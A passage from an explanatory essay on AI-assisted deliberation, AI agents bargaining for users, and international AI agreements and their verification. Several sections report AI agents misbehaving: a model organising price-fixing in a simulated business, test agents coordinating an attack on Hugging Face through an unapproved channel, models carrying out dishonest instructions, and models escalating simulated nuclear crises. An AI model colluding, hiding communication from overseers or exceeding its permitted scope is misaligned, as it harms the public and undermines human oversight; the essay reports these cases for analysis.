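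To make the process fair, the machine also has to predict everyone's rankings correctly, not just count them equally. Language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in dialect or struggle to explain themselves. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the machine's predictions.

Some people may refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If 40% of a town are sceptics, and they are half as likely as other residents to join, they will make up only 25% of the participants. If they also have distinctive views on policing or automation, the AI could misrepresent the town's views even if it represents every participant fairly.

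### Polis and Taiwan

Polis, an online platform older than today's language models, lets thousands of people submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them, but it does not write a group statement.

Comparing support across groups of voters can reveal common ground that an ordinary poll would miss. Suppose 100 people vote, and the software finds one group of 80 and another of 20. 85% of the large group and 10% of the small one support statement X, or 70 people in total. 60% of each group support statement Y, or 60 people. A poll would rank X first, but only Y has majority support in both groups.

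*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Polis, which maps a disagreement, with the Habermas Machine, which tries to produce a position the group can share. Because Polis only maps the disagreement, it can't hide a conflict behind careful wording or attribute an invented opinion to anyone. But it works mainly from votes, so it makes little use of people's reasons. If two residents oppose a new road, one because of the cost and the other because of the noise, Polis treats them alike, although a tunnel might satisfy only the second.

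Enthusiasts often point to Taiwan. The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* credits AI with "very promising results" there. In the best-known case, in 2015, participants in a public consultation process called vTaiwan used Polis to discuss how the government should regulate Uber. They split into camps for and against the company, but both camps supported some of the same requirements, such as insurance. The government later allowed app-based taxi services that used licensed drivers.

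Unlike the Habermas Machine experiments, this case involved a real decision on a real dispute, but it is weak evidence that Polis changed the outcome. Taxi drivers were also pressing the government to act, and we cannot know what it would have decided without the consultation. The case also predates modern language models, so it is better evidence about well-designed voting than about machines that write compromises. As with the kidney rules, an institution had to be willing to turn the areas of agreement into policy.

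### Help during a conversation

AI can also help people talk to each other directly. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, a 2023 randomised trial by Argyle, Bail and colleagues, Americans who disagreed about gun control chatted in pairs online. Before some of their messages went out, a language model suggested more considerate wordings, such as ones that first acknowledged the other person's point. The sender could accept, edit or ignore them. The suggestions improved the reported quality of the conversations and made people more willing to respect their opponents' right to hold and express their views, but did not shift people's positions on gun policy.

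The Habermas Machine brought people's positions closer without any conversation between them, while the chat assistant improved conversations but left positions unchanged. A society may often need better conversations more than closer positions, since people who will never agree about guns still have to run schools and respond to floods together. However, the participants in both studies had agreed to take part, and people who enjoy insulting strangers online can ignore an assistant's suggestions.

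AI can also moderate a discussion, for instance by making sure everyone gets a turn. Tessler and colleagues cite research on Stanford University's online deliberation platform, where participants rated sessions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. For example, they were as likely to agree that the group had considered opposing arguments. These are participants' own impressions, but they suggest that small groups can deliberate well without a trained moderator for each group, which is a large part of the cost of such events.

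### Is approving a statement deliberation?

Philosophers and political theorists have criticised the Habermas Machine for leaving out most of what makes deliberation valuable. Palomo Hernández (2025) makes this criticism most fully in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*. In deliberation, people justify their views to others who can answer back, and they may change their minds about what they want. The machine's users write opinions and rank statements alone, and an algorithm then predicts what they are likely to approve. He argues that this only combines the preferences people already have.

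The evidence partly answers him. Some people did change their positions, and the critiques improved the statements even after the researchers adjusted for the extra time and effort. Privacy also has advantages, because nobody can dominate the group and people may say things they would hide from their neighbours. But a change of position doesn't show that anyone weighed an argument. People reported moving closer to the group's view in 30% of discussions, and the measures of agreement don't show whether they moved because the statement gave a good reason or merely because the group seemed to agree.

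Palomo Hernández also objects that, under the machine's design, only agreement counts as success. When two groups have irreconcilable interests, recognising this can be better than approving a vague sentence. He argues that the machine's designers misread Habermas, who wanted people to enter a debate open to agreement but described actual consensus as "unattainable". Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces.

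DeepMind's researchers reply that common ground can include a clear account of a disagreement. For example, a group might agree on building more homes but disagree on where to put them, and a statement of both points would give the council a useful agenda for its next meeting. This is a good answer in principle, but the machine chooses whichever statement it predicts people will rank highly, and they may prefer a pleasant generality to an accurate description of their disagreement. An organiser who wanted the disagreement on record would have to ask for it explicitly.

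How the designers choose the questions also matters. In the experiments, a language model wrote the questions and the researchers removed any they thought likely to provoke offensive comments, so participants had no control over the agenda. Palomo Hernández accepts that this is easy to fix, because the machine could work equally well with questions that participants chose.

The choice of voting rule is harder to avoid, because no rule is neutral. Suppose four people would give statement D a score of 9 out of 10 and the fifth would give it 1, while all five would give statement E a 6. D has the higher average and would win a vote by 4 to 1, but a rule that protects the least satisfied person would choose E. Tessler and colleagues see an advantage in a rule that people can inspect and change, since a human mediator makes the same kind of choice without stating it. Participants get that advantage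 only if they know which rule the machine uses and have some say in it. Palomo Hernández doubts that a company such as Google should make these choices for a democracy, and suspects that projects like this one also serve to make AI more appealing to the public.

His remaining worry is that people may get worse at arguing and listening if they no longer need to do either to reach agreement. The experiments did not test this. Participants often said they had learned about other people's views, which counts against the worry, but they took part for only a few hours. The mathematics experiments suggest that much depends on how people use the tool. A group that argues before asking the machine for a draft still gets practice that it would miss if it only approved drafts.

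He adds that political parties, unions and campaign groups normally connect small discussions to the wider public, and that the machine bypasses them. But these organisations could use it themselves. Tessler and colleagues suggest that it could help a party draft its platform or a neighbourhood association settle a local dispute. The members would still meet and argue afterwards, and their organisation could act on what they agreed. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly accepts the experiments' statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic life.

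Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a design to address these criticisms. Every group statement would have to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming any remaining conflict. The system would also link each clause to the contributions behind it. To check a link, it would remove a resident's comment and rewrite the clause to see whether it changed. Participants could challenge at least three clauses per round, and no statement would be final until people had ratified it. These rules would make false agreement easier to detect, but Zaghouani has not yet tested them, and a city with thousands of participants might struggle to handle all the challenges.

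### When AI deliberates for people

Even with the Habermas Machine, people have to write opinions, read drafts and vote, so few could use it for every decision that affects them. Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues launched, removes most of that work. One of its creators, Michiel Bakker, also helped build the Habermas Machine. Each user gets an AI agent, which interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent regularly looks for open discussions and joins those it judges it knows enough about. There it writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the proposed statements, and it can also propose its own. The site uses the Schulze method to pick a winner, which it updates whenever an agent joins or a user makes a correction.

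By the time of the paper, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions in each discussion were, with higher scores meaning more alike. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, while opinions based on a fresh interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is".

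This looks like the homogenisation that researchers have found in other AI writing. When an agent has little information about its user, it may express the opinion the model usually produces instead of the user's. But agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. That comparison is weak because it includes only 33 opinions based on a fresh interview, and the users who completed one may have had stronger or more unusual views.

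Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email shows them the item most likely to be wrong. But of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. If a user tells her agent that it has misunderstood her views on immigration, it will use the correction in future discussions, but she has to find and fix its earlier opinions herself, which takes longer the more active the agent has been.

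The platform also provides some evidence on whether consensus statements are too vague. Low and colleagues tried ten ways of producing a statement, then had two AI models judge how well each result represented the agents' users and how easily a government could act on it. They conclude that the two goals trade off against each other. Habermolt's own method came first for representation, but scored 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a government could act on its statements. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

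The judges disagreed about how much less representative the specific statements were. Both compared each method with a basic summary of the opinions. One judge rated the specific statements more representative than the summary only 26% of the time. The other did so 87% of the time, not far below its 93% for Habermolt's own method, so by its ratings a statement can be specific and still be almost as representative. The users could settle the question, but the researchers did not ask them how well the statements represented their views.

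AI representatives go furthest towards solving the problem of participation, since an agent can attend far more meetings than its user could. They are also the hardest to defend for anyone who values deliberation because it changes the people who take part. Low and colleagues acknowledge that users are absent for most of the process and may learn from it only if they read the result. A user's agent could concede a point after hearing an excellent argument against her position, without her finding out.

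Such an agreement would also be a poor basis for joint action. Each of the two towns on the river needs to know that the other will build its half of the barrier. If their residents' agents approve the barrier unanimously but few residents have read the statement, neither town learns much about whether the other's voters will pay for it. An elected representative can also make a deal that most voters never read, but she usually has the authority to commit them and can lose her seat if they object. Habermolt's agents have no such authority, and its users can change or withdraw what their agents said at any time, which protects the users but means that a consensus on the platform doesn't commit them.

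## Would AI agents make agreements easier to reach and keep?

A Habermolt agent can only state its user's opinion, but an AI agent with access to its user's bank account could commit her to a deal. Many deals that would benefit everyone involved never happen because of what economists call transaction costs, the time and money it takes to find the right partners, bargain with them and make sure everyone keeps their promises. Optimists think AI agents could do most of this work for almost nothing.

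Suppose a factory gains 15,000 a year from noisy machines, and the noise costs each of 1,000 residents 20, or 20,000 in total. Stopping the noise would create a surplus of 5,000. If each resident paid the factory 16 to stop, the factory would be 1,000 better off and each resident 4 better off. But if bargaining costs each resident 10 in time and legal fees, or 10,000 in total, that is twice the surplus, so the noise continues. If AI agents reduce that cost to 1 per resident, the deal goes ahead and leaves a surplus of 4,000.

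The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle such conflicts privately if bargaining took little money or effort. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier expects AI agents to make bargaining that easy. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He thinks governments impose blunt rules, such as a ban on all traffic in a street, largely because the people affected have had no practical way to bargain over the details.

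### Finding, bargaining and enforcing

Krier imagines a delivery truck approaching a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent asks a fee for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent compares that fee with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the other agents drop their fees to clear the road. People could never negotiate such deals themselves, because each is worth only pennies.

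*The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and three other economists, makes a similar case for ordinary markets. An agent costs little to run, so it can bargain with many landlords at once and start 18 months before a summer rental. Agents could also make better matching methods practical. In one method, each job seeker applies to her first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps its best applicants and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. When the rejections stop, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their current matches. Few job markets use this method because people don't want to rank thousands of employers, but an agent could produce the ranking from a conversation with its user.

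Some evidence suggests that AI can do part of this work well. Shahidi and colleagues cite a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel (2025) with about 70,000 job applicants. Interviews by an AI voice agent led to 12% more job offers than interviews by human recruiters. However, people still made the hiring decisions, and the AI wasn't bargaining for anyone.

Agents may be most useful for keeping agreements. *Scaling Trust* (2026) sets out a research programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing with nearly £50 million. The programme aims to let agents make promises they can't break, using cryptography or secure hardware. *Scaling Trust* also suggests that agents could read one another's code before agreeing to anything.

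This could help even when interests conflict. In the earlier fishing example, each country gained by overfishing whatever the other did. Suppose an agent controls each fleet and respects the quota only if the other agent's code does the same. A country that changed its code to overfish would get 3 instead of 5, because the other agent would detect the change and overfish too. So each country does better by respecting the quota, which gives both 4. But this works only if the code controls the boats. If a captain can switch the system off and fish at night, the countries still need inspectors.

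ARIA plans to test agents in open competitions, scoring them on whether they complete a task and protect their users' information while rival teams try to trick them. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an early project on whether agents that don't trust one another can negotiate and follow their own contracts. ARIA believes it can work on coordination before anyone has made agents fully capable or aligned. That is reasonable for research, but if two agents misunderstand their users, a secure contract between them will enforce a deal that neither user wants.

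### What people keep to themselves

Bargaining can fail even when it takes no time, effort or money, because people have a reason to hide what a deal is worth to them. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only what an item is worth to them, and who can't be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. They proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal if taking part is voluntary, both sides do best by being honest and nobody outside subsidises the deal.

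It is difficult to make honesty the best strategy for both sides. Suppose the seller would accept anything above 40 and the buyer would pay anything up to 70. A mediator can remove the buyer's reason to understate his valuation by charging him 40, the lowest valuation at which the deal would still go through, and remove the seller's reason to overstate hers by paying her 70. Both sides can then safely tell the truth, but the mediator has to cover the difference of 30. Without that money, any procedure that keeps both sides honest has to give up some worthwhile deals.

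For two people, the loss may be modest. If each person's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the best possible procedure completes only deals with a surplus of at least 25, but those deals provide 84% of the total potential gain. Large groups can do far worse. Mailath and Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when a project needs everyone's consent, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if everyone knows the project is worthwhile.

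Faster agents don't change this, since the theorem already assumes that bargaining costs nothing. Agents that can prove facts about their users might change it. Krier describes a health insurer that offers a discount to customers whose agents share their eating habits and discourage sugary purchases. Suppose half the customers cost the insurer 1,000 a year, half cost 3,000, and everyone pays 2,000. If the first half share their data and pay 1,000, the insurer can infer that everyone who refuses costs 3,000 and charge them that much. This solves the problem of hidden information, but customers now have to pay to keep their data private, and the least healthy lose the most.

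### Free riders and hold-outs

In the factory example, a resident who refuses to pay still gets a quiet night if enough others pay. She gains 20, while a resident who pays 16 and spends 1 on bargaining gains only 3. The factory needs 938 payments of 16 to cover its loss, so up to 62 residents can refuse without ruining the deal, and each resident would gain more by being one of them.

Agents could easily arrange pledges that take effect only if 938 people sign. This would reassure residents who were willing to pay but doubted that others would, much as greater trust reassured the two towns on the river. Some residents might still be tempted to let others pay. The agents could require all 1,000 to sign, but then one stubborn resident could block the deal.

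Blocking an agreement can also be profitable. Suppose residents have a legal right to quiet and the factory stands to gain 25,000. It could pay every resident 20 and still come out ahead. But if 24 residents hold out for 300 each, the total rises to 26,720 and the factory abandons the deal. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which residents privately enter the least they would accept. Software then makes the factory a single offer, with the same price for every resident. He argues that exaggerating wouldn't increase anyone's payment and might prevent the deal.

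That is true for most residents, but not for the one with the highest minimum. If everyone has to consent, the common price must be at least her minimum. If she would accept 20 but enters 24, she raises her own payment by 4, and the factory can still afford it. Fixing the price in advance at 22 would remove this incentive to overstate, but a night-shift worker who needs 40 to cover her loss would then block the deal, or lose out if a majority could overrule her.

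Krier suggests two further safeguards. Owners would pay tax on whatever value they claimed, so a household that put an absurd price on its home would be taxed on that price. Groups that vetoed a project would compensate the people who lost out from the veto. Both rules discourage hold-outs, but a voluntary club could not impose them on people who declined to join. A government would have to impose them, and citizens would first have to agree on the rules through ordinary politics.

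### Who holds the right, and who can pay

If the residents in the factory case had a right to quiet from the start, the factory would have to pay them 20,000 to make noise worth only 15,000 to it. It would stop the noise without any bargaining, so a sensible law can do more than excellent agents. Krier accepts that societies must decide collectively who starts with which rights, and he would begin with the rights that courts already recognise. When people disagree about who should have those rights, cheap agents may simply help both sides argue for longer.

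The result of bargaining depends on what people can pay as well as how much they suffer. If the residents were poorer and could afford only 10 each, they could offer 10,000 at most, and the factory would keep its noisy machines even though the residents would lose just as much sleep. Krier proposes using equal votes instead of prices for some community decisions, and having governments or charities fund basic agents for people who can't afford them, much as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer.

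A basic agent may not be enough if the other side has a better one. Krier notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, but Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent's performance may depend on how much computing power its owner buys. They cite Zhu and colleagues (2025), who had language models bargain with one another as buyers and sellers. Different models got significantly different results for their users, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable deals.

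The agent may also work for someone other than its user. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agents that a shopping site provides and agents that customers bring themselves. The site's agent works well there and needs no setup, but it may steer customers towards products that earn the site more. A customer's own agent is more likely to act in the customer's interest, though the site may block it.

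Easier contact can also flood employers with job applications, much as it floods public offices with letters. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by checking identities and charging for posts or messages. These charges would deliberately restore some transaction costs. The economists leave open whether agents will make people better off overall.

### How people behave when AI acts for them

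A business owner who would never lie to a customer might tell an agent to get the best price and not ask how. In 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether delegating to a machine makes people less honest. In the main task, people earned more for reporting higher dice rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow in reporting them, and 12 to 16% when they only had to set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

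The researchers also had people give written instructions to language models or to other people. The models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions, and explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may refuse more often. The finding about dice is less likely to become outdated, because it concerns what people ask for when they don't have to spell it out. Owners would therefore probably be more honest if software made them state what their agent may say or conceal.

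People may also behave worse towards an agent than towards the person it represents. Dvorak and colleagues (2025) had 3,552 people play two-player games about fairness, trust and cooperation, including a version of the problem facing the two towns. In some games, an early version of ChatGPT made the other player's decisions, though a real person still received the money. In those games, participants were less fair, trusting and cooperative, and coordinated less well. These effects disappeared when participants weren't sure whether they faced a person or ChatGPT.

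Disclosing that an agent is making the decisions could reduce the trust that joint action needs, but concealing it would deceive the other side. Attitudes may change as people get used to agents, and an agent that can prove it will keep a promise, which the early ChatGPT could not do, might earn more trust than a stranger.

### How agents behave with each other

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI agents can share a resource without destroying it. In one scenario, five agents fished a lake that held 100 tons of fish. Each month they decided how much to catch and could talk to one another. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons. The agents could safely catch 10 tons each, because the remaining 50 would grow back to 100. If each tried to catch 12 every month, the lake would fall to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and would be empty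 in the third.

Most of the 15 models tested emptied the lake, and even the best kept the resource from running out for a full year in fewer than 54% of runs across the scenarios. The agents did worse when they couldn't talk and better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. All the models were from 2024 or earlier, and many failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their choices. Later models are much better at this.

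Better reasoning doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested how much models would contribute to a common fund when they could choose to join a group that could punish free riders. Some conventional models kept cooperation high, while models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, often took advantage of the others' contributions. An agent that reasons well may understand both why the group needs its contribution and how much it would gain by keeping it, in which case its instructions and training matter more than its intelligence.

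### Cooperation against everyone else

AI agents that are good at helping people preserve a fishery may also be good at helping a cartel keep prices high, because both require each party to hold back when it would gain by breaking the agreement.

Software can learn to collude without being told to. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing programs in a simulated market learned by trial and error to charge more than competitive prices. If one cut its price, the other punished it with a temporary price war. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that agents based on GPT-4 also reached high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms, so it may be legal for programs to raise prices without communicating with each other.

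In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported that a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had gone further and organised price-fixing with its rivals while running a simulated vending-machine business. Andon Labs had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, but a real owner might give much the same instruction.

AI agents have also coordinated outside markets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents were meant to work in isolation but had exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and that hundreds of them had joined the attack. Agents can therefore organise on a large scale without anyone asking them to. But these agents came from one developer and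 were taking the same test, so the incident is weaker evidence that agents working for rival owners would cooperate.

Secret communication would make such behaviour harder to detect. ARIA lists hiding the true nature of an exchange from oversight among the things agents can do that people can't. It also acknowledges that teaching agents cryptography might help them or their owners collude against the public. It plans an oversight board for its competitions, but the board can't control how others use the tools once they are public.

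Agents can also make a conflict worse even when nobody intends it. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used simple software to price a biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the second set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised the prices by about 27%, until the book was listed at more than $23 million. Nobody was hurt, because nobody had to buy the book and a person eventually noticed.

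Similar feedback would be much more dangerous between armed forces. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues simulated eight countries run by AI agents, and all five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. In a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played out 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in nearly all of them. The later models reasoned more skilfully about their opponents but were no more restrained. Models may treat a simulation as a game, and real governments would probably keep people in charge of such decisions, so these results don't predict what would happen in a real crisis.

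### Losing track of the deals

People can lose control of their affairs even when agents neither collude nor fight. An agent that makes 200 small deals a day and misjudges 1% of them makes two mistakes a day, which its user may never notice. But if it asked her about every deal, it would save her no time. Shahidi and colleagues therefore think an agent has to learn when to act and when to ask. They also warn that consumers will find it harder to inspect exchanges between agents.

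Small errors matter most when people's preferences are complicated. A home seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, which an agent can easily understand. A buyer may care about schools, light, noise and dozens of other things, some of which she discovers only when she visits the house. ARIA wants agents to give their users a short, verifiable report of what they did. Such a report could prove that an agent followed its instructions, but the user would still have to decide whether those instructions were right.

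People without agents could lose from other people's deals. If every family on one street charges a passing truck a fee for its fumes, the truck's agent may send it down a poorer street where nobody has an agent to ask for one. The software would record this as a successful bargain, even though the fumes had only moved to the poorer street. Publicly funded agents would help, as would a legal limit on fumes that protected every street.

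### Tools that favour open cooperation

*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes AI tools that could help people reason and coordinate. Forethought hopes developers will build them soon enough to help societies manage more powerful AI. The tools are proposals, and there is little evidence yet of how well they would work.

Some of the tools would help people reach agreements. One would quickly find where a group agrees and disagrees, another would introduce people with shared interests, and a third would let each party's agent negotiate through a neutral system that could receive confidential information without passing it on. Cheap AI arbitrators would settle disputes. An AI auditor could examine a company's records, answer pre-agreed questions about them and then delete its copy, so that a partner could check a promise without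 seeing trade secrets.

Other tools would improve shared knowledge. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) propose adding context notes to misleading content anywhere on the internet, not just on platforms such as X, and flagging persuasive but misleading sentences. Readers could also check how reliable a speaker has been on a subject or trace a claim to its origin. Public notes could also build common knowledge, which a chatbot's private answer can't.

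Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) include tools for strategic awareness, which would help people look ahead. One is a forecasting service as easy to use as a search engine. It would turn a vague question into several precise ones, look up how often similar things had happened, and estimate the probabilities. Another tool would run hundreds of simulations of a plan and show which decisions made the most difference. Developers can improve the forecasts by checking them against events, but they would have to wait until 2030 to check a scenario set in that year.

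A practitioner of scenario planning, commenting on Forethought's newsletter, objected that the exercise often matters more than the document it produces. Officials who spend a day imagining futures together practise a skill and may think of options that an automated system would miss. An agency could keep those benefits by having officials write their own scenarios before seeing any automated ones.

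Forethought recognises that the same tools could help firms fix prices, criminals find partners or officers plot a coup. It therefore wants developers to focus on "defense-favoured" versions, which help a society more than they help those who would exploit it. This mostly means making tools widely available and their workings transparent, and giving public oversight bodies better ways to check what institutions do. The group also warns that if better foresight takes ever more computing power, the rich could use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. It expects the tools to do more good than harm, but calls this a judgement that people should revisit.

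Openness favours honest groups because conspirators have more to hide. The two towns lose nothing by publishing their agreement to build a barrier, whereas a cartel that published its prices would risk prosecution. Cartels also tend to break down when members cheat or confess, and a confidential AI auditor could remove much of that weakness by letting members check on one another in secret. But a rule against all confidential tools would also block many worthwhile agreements, including some between governments that want to prove they have kept a promise without revealing military secrets.

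## Can states agree on long-term rules while AI moves quickly?

Governments have to agree on what they are promising before any of them can prove it has kept its promise, and agreements on large dangers have usually taken years. People who want an international agreement on AI often point to two earlier successes: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

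| Step | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal or warning | 1958, by Ireland at the United Nations | 1974, by two chemists |
| Bargaining over a text | From 1965 | From December 1986 |
| Signing | July 1968 | September 1987 |
| Entry into force | March 1970 | January 1989 |

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol each took more than a decade from start to finish, and the delay did harm. France and China both tested their first nuclear weapons between Ireland's proposal for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its signing. But much of that time was spent persuading governments that they needed a treaty. Once enough governments wanted the Montreal Protocol, they agreed on its text in nine months, building on a looser agreement from 1985.

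The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about four and a half years from the first American draft to its entry into force, and AI could change a great deal in that time. The non-profit METR tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. By some recent estimates, that length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double 12 times in four years, increasing roughly 4,000-fold.

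That figure depends heavily on the doubling time. If task length doubled every seven months, as METR estimated in 2025 from the previous six years, it would grow only about 116-fold in four years. On the faster trend, task length would grow from 16 hours today to 65,536 hours in four years, or about 33 years of full-time work. Nobody can test tasks that long, and METR already has too few long tasks to measure the newest models well. Most of its tasks are software problems with clear answers, and a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't twice as useful or twice as dangerous. Progress also relies on spending on chips and electricity, which can't grow this fast for ever. Negotiators can still conclude from the trend that the AI systems they are arguing about may not be the ones in use when their rules take effect.

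### How speed could make agreement harder

Governments need time to consult experts, win over legislatures and find out what the other side will accept. They sometimes move fast. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and a month later they negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks. But they had been arguing about a test ban since 1958, so each already knew the other's position. Governments that start to discuss a danger only once it is urgent don't have that advantage.

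Rapid progress could also increase the reward for breaking an agreement first. Suppose two countries each gain 4 units a year while both respect a limit on AI. A country that secretly breaks the limit gains 5 in the first year, but the other then retaliates and both get 3 a year. Let δ be the chance, each year, that the two are still dealing with each other a year later. Respecting the limit is the better choice if

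δ ≥ (gain from cheating first − gain from cooperating) / (gain from cheating first − gain under retaliation)

With these numbers, δ has to be at least 50%, but if AI raises the first year's gain from cheating to 13, δ has to be at least 90%. If cheating gave one side a permanent lead, the other could never retaliate, so the prospect of future cooperation would not restrain either side.

Some people doubt that AI offers such a prize. A lead may not last if rivals can copy the methods behind it, and a country that races carelessly may lose control of its own systems. The more likely an accident is to hurt both sides, the less either gains by cheating on an agreement. But governments act on what they believe about the prize, and President Trump has said that the AI race will have a winner and a loser, with no second place.

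Governments may also misjudge how far their rivals have got. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had very few. Satellites can't show what an AI model is able to do, and even its developer may take months to find out. However, *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of competition to build powerful AI by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, found that danger increased when competitors knew more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. It may therefore be safer for countries to learn whether a rival is keeping an agreement than to learn how close it is to winning.

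A treaty can also go out of date while everyone obeys it. Suppose countries ban training runs that use more than 10^26 calculations. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, then four years after the treaty was signed, a run just under the limit would produce a model that would have needed 64 times as much computing at the time of signing. The estimate is uncertain, but any fixed limit would become less restrictive to some degree as methods improved.

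The Montreal Protocol has a good way of updating long-term rules. Its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals already covered, and the decision binds all of them without another round of ratification. They first agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and within three years they had agreed to eliminate them. Nuclear inspectors had no such procedure. They learned in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, but governments took until 1997 to agree on a stronger model for inspections. Under an AI treaty, a standing committee could lower a limit every few months, but countries may hesitate to join if they expect others to outvote them.

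### What AI could do for negotiators

AI could speed up some of this work. In the late 1970s, delegates negotiating the law of the sea used a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to see how proposed fees would affect companies that mined the seabed. The model helped rival blocs settle the financial terms, partly because no delegation had built it. An AI system could analyze every draft clause in a similar way overnight, including for small countries that can't afford teams of economists. However, Chinese and American delegations might not trust forecasts from models built by each other's companies.

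AI could also look for packages that both sides would accept. Suppose getting its way on inspections is worth 8 points to one country and on chip exports 2, and the other country has the opposite priorities. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 5. If each gives way on the issue it cares less about, each gets 8. A diplomat can spot that trade, but 20 issues with three options each allow about 3.5 billion packages. A computer can search these quickly. It can reliably find a good one only if the countries describe their priorities honestly, and they have the same reasons to be dishonest as people whose AI agents bargain for them.

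Machine translation would mainly help small delegations keep up with drafts in several languages, but it can't resolve wording that governments dispute on purpose. After Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in September 2026, the White House used the term "SI", for "super intelligence", and claimed that the leaders had agreed on it. The Chinese foreign ministry kept using "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

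### What inspectors can and cannot check

AI may be most useful for checking compliance, for instance by comparing satellite images to find new data centres. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city, which makes it hard to hide. In a 2024 review, Wasil and colleagues described ten ways to detect forbidden training or unauthorised data centres. Some, such as satellite images, customs records and whistleblowers, need no cooperation from the suspected country. Others need inspectors on site or special features in the chips.

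Inspectors who find a data centre still have to learn what it is being used for. Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes having each chip occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it is working on, while the developer keeps a record of its training runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and check them against the record, partly by repeating small pieces of the training. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one chip from that run about 95% of the time.

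But sampling works only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips. Chips in a secret warehouse would never appear in the sample, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory. Tracking is easier because few factories make the most advanced chips. However, companies have already sold millions of chips without the necessary features, and China is building its own supply.

Baker and colleagues suggest six largely independent layers of checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. If each layer caught a violation half the time, and they failed independently, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. This figure is hypothetical, because nobody has built such a system. They stress that much of the technology does not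 exist yet or has not been tested against someone determined to cheat, and that states could abuse such monitoring to concentrate power.

These methods apply to large amounts of computing, so they leave several things unchecked. Inspectors can't tell how capable a model is by counting chips, because better techniques get more out of the same hardware. They may miss small projects that modify an existing model. Once someone has copied a finished model onto a few storage drives, inspectors can't be sure of finding every copy. They also can't confirm how an army uses a model, since a log might show that an officer approved a strike but not whether she gave it any thought.

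### Companies propose to slow down

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter wasn't binding, since employees can't commit their companies, but it brought the argument for a slower pace into the industry.

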